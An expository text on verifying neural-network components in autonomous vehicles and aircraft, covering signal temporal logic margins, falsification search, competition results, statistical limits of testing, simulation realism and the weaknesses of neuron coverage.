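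The method still finds real faults. In many images, the face network missed clearly visible glasses, and the researchers suspect that the person's gender influenced the result. The method's main limitation for a vehicle is that it tests one image at a time. Engineers need a simulator to check whether a network misses the same obstacle in ten successive images, or whether the aircraft stops in time.

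### How far a trace is from failing

A pass-or-fail verdict gives little guidance on what to test next. An aircraft that stays within 0.4 metres of the centreline and one that drifts to 2.9 metres both pass a limit of 3 metres, though the second run is much more interesting to a tester. Signal temporal logic (STL), which deals with real-valued signals, can measure this difference. Besides true or false, it assigns a number to each trace, the *satisfaction margin*, which is positive if the trace meets the requirement and negative if it violates it. (The literature calls this number robustness. It has nothing to do with the local robustness of a network to changes in pixels.)

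Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the standard rules, which build the margin of a formula from the margins of its parts:

| Formula | Margin |
|---|---|
| *h* ≥ 0 | The value of *h* |
| ¬*φ* | The margin of *φ* with its sign reversed |
| *φ* ∧ *ψ* | The smaller of the two margins |
| *φ* ∨ *ψ* | The larger of the two margins |
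| G over a time window, *φ* | The lowest margin of *φ* at any time in the window |
| F over a time window, *φ* | The highest margin of *φ* at any time in the window |

For "stay within 3 metres of the centreline", *h* is 3 − |*y*|, where *y* is the offset in metres. Offsets of 0.4, 1.1 and 2.6 metres give *h* values of 2.6, 1.9 and 0.4. G takes the lowest value, so the margin of the trace is 0.4 metres. If the aircraft then drifts to 3.5 metres, the margin becomes −0.5 metres.

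An "if … then" requirement works in the same way, because *A* → *B* means ¬*A* ∨ *B*. Suppose the aircraft must be slower than 5 metres per second whenever an obstacle is closer than 20 metres. If the obstacle is 60 metres away and the speed is 8 metres per second, the margin is the larger of 60 − 20 = 40 and 5 − 8 = −3, which is 40. Raising the speed would lower only the −3, so a search that tries to lower the margin will bring the obstacle closer. This leads the search towards scenes that trigger the requirement and away from scenes that satisfy it vacuously.

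The calculation also has a flaw, because it compares metres with metres per second. A signal with much larger values than the other, such as engine revolutions next to road speed, can hide the other's influence on the margin. True-or-false signals, such as the network's report *d*, have no intermediate values, so a requirement about *d* alone gives the search no direction. An engineer can often use the network's confidence score instead, or the distance at which it first reports the obstacle.

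### Lowering the margin until the requirement fails

Researchers call the search for a violating trace *falsification*. An optimizer proposes the parameters of a scene, the simulator runs it, a program computes the margin, and the optimizer uses the result to choose the next scene. The search stops when the margin drops below zero. Here is how it might go for the centreline requirement, with invented numbers:

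| Run | Sun above the horizon | Starting offset | Largest offset | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60° | 0 m | 1.2 m | 1.8 m |
| 2 | 60° | 1 m | 1.5 m | 1.5 m |
| 3 | 20° | 1 m | 2.6 m | 0.4 m |
| 4 | 5° | 1 m | 2.2 m | 0.8 m |
| 5 | 15° | 1.5 m | 3.5 m | −0.5 m |

In run 2, a worse starting position lowers the margin a little, and in run 3, a low sun lowers it a lot. Run 4 sets the sun too low, so the optimizer returns to a slightly higher sun and increases the starting offset. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the first four runs would all have had the same result.

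In real systems, the margin rarely falls steadily towards a violation. It can jump when a small change in the scene makes the network recognise something else, and a search that only accepts steps that lower the margin can get stuck at a scene where the margin is low but the requirement still holds. Simulated annealing, a common method, therefore accepts some steps that raise the margin. Other tools learn a fast approximation of the system and search that first.

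*Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019) was an early application of this approach to complete vehicles containing neural networks. Most earlier work had looked for small changes to an image that make a network misclassify it. Tuncali and colleagues instead searched over scene configurations and judged the behaviour of the whole car in a loop of sensing, planning and steering. They did this because a control loop tolerates some errors, so an image that fools the network may not change where the car goes.

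The Sim-ATAV framework uses covering arrays for parameters with a few distinct values, such as the model of a vehicle, and falsification to search for requirement violations. It simulates cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner), and models which objects each sensor can detect. Engineers can therefore write fair requirements on perception, such as requiring the system to classify another vehicle correctly within one second after it becomes visible to the lidar. By combining such a requirement with one on collisions, they can search for sensor failures that end in a crash.

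Engineers don't need to write STL to use this kind of search. Formica, George and colleagues (2025), in *Search-based Testing of Simulink Models with Requirements Tables*, compute a comparable number from the rows of a Simulink Requirements Table. They tested 60 combinations of variants of three models and their tables, and the tool found a failure in 85% of them. Three of these failures were in a cruise controller and had been missed by the tool used in an earlier study. The search took an average of 73.4, 6.6 and 24.1 iterations on the three models. The researchers created the variants themselves, so 85% is not an estimate of how often the tool finds faults that occur in practice. The tool treats the model as a black box, so the method is the same whether or not the model contains a neural network.

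### What the competitions show

Developers of falsification tools compare them every year on shared problems. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, which included eight tools. Each tool had ten attempts per requirement and up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. An independent program then checked many of the reported failures.

In one problem, a neural network controls the position of a magnet floating in the air. Whenever the magnet is too far from its target, the controller must bring it back within two seconds and hold it there for one second. The competition uses this requirement with two tolerances, roughly 3% and 4% of the target position. These are the results when tools could choose the form of the input signal:

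| Search | 3%: successful attempts | Mean simulations | 4%: successful attempts | Mean simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10 of 10 | 38.6 | 0 of 10 | – |
| ForeSee | 10 of 10 | 72.9 | 9 of 10 | 326.1 |
| Ψ-TaLiRo | 10 of 10 | 366.9 | 0 of 10 | – |
| ARIsTEO | 3 of 10 | 25.0 | 0 of 10 | – |

(The means leave out unsuccessful attempts. Ψ-TaLiRo's figures date from the 2025 round, and it shares its 1,500 simulations among all requirements on a model.)

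With the stricter tolerance, failures are common and random search finds them faster than most of the optimizers. Random search found no failures in 15,000 simulations with the looser tolerance, while ForeSee, which is designed to handle signals of different scales, found one in nine out of ten attempts. An engineer should therefore start with random scenes, which take no effort to set up, but shouldn't conclude much if they all pass.

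The checking program also rejected some failures reported by FalCAuN, one of the tools, because FalCAuN samples signals only at intervals, while the program evaluates the full signal. Any requirement written over ticks can give wrong results for the same reason if the ticks are too far apart.

Researchers have recently begun using language models, as well as optimizers, to search for inputs that violate a requirement. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini the requirement, the signal names and the results of the last ten runs, and asked it for the next input. One requirement is that a car's speed stay at or below 120 during the first 20 seconds. Full throttle for only the first part of the run gives a peak speed of 119.6 in that window, a margin of 0.42. Full throttle throughout violates the requirement, with a peak of 120.2 and a margin of −0.21. Random search never found a violation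 in ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations each. The language model found one with its first input every time, presumably because the words "throttle" and "speed" suggest what to try.

It matched or beat the best tool from the 2025 competition on 14 of 21 requirements, despite a limit of 100 simulations. On four others it found nothing, where other tools succeeded. On the floating magnet with the stricter tolerance, it succeeded only once in ten attempts, while random search always succeeds. A plausible explanation is that knowing what a throttle does helps with a car, but the signal names don't indicate where a trained controller is weak. The problems have also been public for years, so they may have been in the model's training data.

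The networks in these competition problems receive a few numbers, such as a position or a flow rate, rather than camera images. Each simulation takes little computation compared with rendering a realistic airfield. The results show which search methods are promising, but not how many simulations it takes to find a fault in a vision system.

### What a run of passed tests is worth

Suppose the search finds no more failures, and the aircraft then passes *n* tests in a row on randomly chosen scenes. If the true probability of failure per test is *p*, the chance of passing all of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest *p* that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, which is approximately

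*p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

To show that the system fails in fewer than one scene in 1,000, engineers need about 3,000 tests without a failure. If one test fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of tests, so they would need about 4,700 tests.

Aviation's guide figure for a catastrophic failure is a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. Showing that a system meets it would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, which is more than 340,000 years, or 340 years on a thousand simulators running in real time.

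Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, made this argument about ordinary software in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also argued that combining several independent versions of a program doesn't solve the problem, because testing can't establish at the level required that the versions fail independently, so this has to be assumed. Suppose a camera system and a radar system each miss an obstacle in at most 3 of every 100,000 hours, which engineers can demonstrate with about 100,000 hours of testing each. If the two fail independently, both miss the obstacle in about one in a billion hours. But heavy rain may blind both at once, and showing that they fail together this rarely would again take billions of hours of testing.

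One can object that nobody should ask for one in a billion from a network alone. That is a fair point, and designs with a separate safety function ask for much less. A bound of one in 1,000 is within reach, but it relies on conditions that are easy to break:

- **The tests must be independent.** At ten images per second, 3,000 images are only five minutes of taxiing. If the images come from a single run, they are closer to one test than to 3,000.
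- **The scenes must occur as often in the tests as in operation.** Suppose only 30 of the 3,000 scenes are at night. Passing all 30 is compatible with a failure rate of almost 10% at night. If the airline then does half its taxiing in the dark, the overall failure rate could be nearly 5%, fifty times the bound.
- **The choice of scenes must not depend on earlier results.** An optimizer concentrates on difficult scenes, so the share of its runs that fail says little about how often the aircraft would fail in service. If 1,500 guided simulations find no failure, 3/1,500 isn't a valid bound either.

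The statistical claim therefore depends on the ranges in the Scenic program. If the program makes every sun angle between 5 and 60 degrees equally likely, the bound applies to an airfield where that is true.

Some tools are designed both to search for violations and to estimate where they lie. Khandait and colleagues describe one, Part-X, which divides the input space into regions, samples each one and fits a statistical model to the margins. This uses simulations more efficiently than plain random testing, but it assumes that the margin changes smoothly within small regions. That assumption may not hold for a vision network that suddenly stops recognising a van.

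Retraining can change all the weights of a network, whereas changing a programmed function usually leaves most of the code as it was. The count of passed tests therefore has to start again after retraining, because 3,000 passes on the old version don't bound the failure rate of the new one. Scenes that the old version failed are still useful for checking that the problem hasn't returned. However, if engineers added those scenes to the training data, passing them shows only that the network has learned these examples.

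Test results can be misleading, even on fresh scenes, if engineers retrain the network until a version passes. A network that fails on one scene in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing on all 3,000 scenes in a test. If a team tries ten such networks, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. Engineers should therefore record the versions that failed as well as the one that passed.

### Simulated and real images

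All these figures apply only to the images in the tests. If the network reacts differently to real images, a bound of one in 1,000 in the simulator may not hold on the airfield.

Tuncali and colleagues expected that the kind of rendering software used in computer games could keep the gap small. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) gives some support for this. Fremont and colleagues selected scenes with Scenic and VerifAI and repeated them on a test track with a real self-driving car. Most of the scenes that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, and nearly all of the safe ones stayed safe. But they tested only a small number of scenes, with one car.

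A generated test image needs to do more than look realistic. The unmodified image generator in RBT4DNN produced pictures that a person would accept as photographs from a car, but they differed systematically from what the network's camera records. Fine-tuning the generator on the right images greatly reduced the difference. For the driving tests, however, those images came from a simulator, as did the images used to train the network under test, so the results don't show how well the generator or the network would perform on a real road.

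Engineers can try to reproduce a simulated failure on a real taxiway, and if they succeed, they have confirmed a fault that they might otherwise have found only by accident. They can't confirm thousands of passes this way, but they can measure the gap between simulation and reality for a specific requirement. For the limit on TaxiNet's position error, G(|*y* − *ŷ*| ≤ 1), they could record real runs with accurate positions, recreate those runs in the simulator and compare the network's errors on the matching images. If the errors agree, engineers can put more trust in the simulated results, at least in the conditions that the recordings cover.

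### Counting neurons

Engineers use code coverage to judge how thoroughly they have tested ordinary software. This is useless for a neural network, because a single image typically runs all of its code. In 2017, *DeepXplore*, by Kexin Pei, Yinzhi Cao and colleagues, proposed *neuron coverage* as a substitute, defined as the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. The idea is that a neuron that never becomes active may contain untested behaviour.

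DeepXplore found thousands of wrong outputs in several kinds of network while trying to raise neuron coverage. This is weak evidence for the measure, because DeepXplore also searched for inputs on which similar networks disagree, and disagreement by itself is a good sign that one of them is wrong.

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the measure more directly by generating tests with higher and lower neuron coverage and comparing them. Higher coverage went with fewer detected faults, images that looked less natural and a narrower range of outputs. This is a serious result because engineers are supposed to maximise the measure, and doing so should at least not make the tests worse.

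Neurons also aren't tied to requirements, so an engineer who learns that 8% of them were never active can't tell whether the missing tests concern children, fog or nothing important. Counting features of the scene is more informative. A covering array shows which pairs of conditions the tests include, and Mozumder and colleagues check that their generated images contain the glossary terms in about the same proportions as the training images. An engineer can also count how often each requirement's condition became true, which is antecedent coverage applied to scenes. If only 12 of 3,000 scenes had a person on the taxiway, a requirement about people on the taxiway was barely tested, however many neurons those scenes activated.
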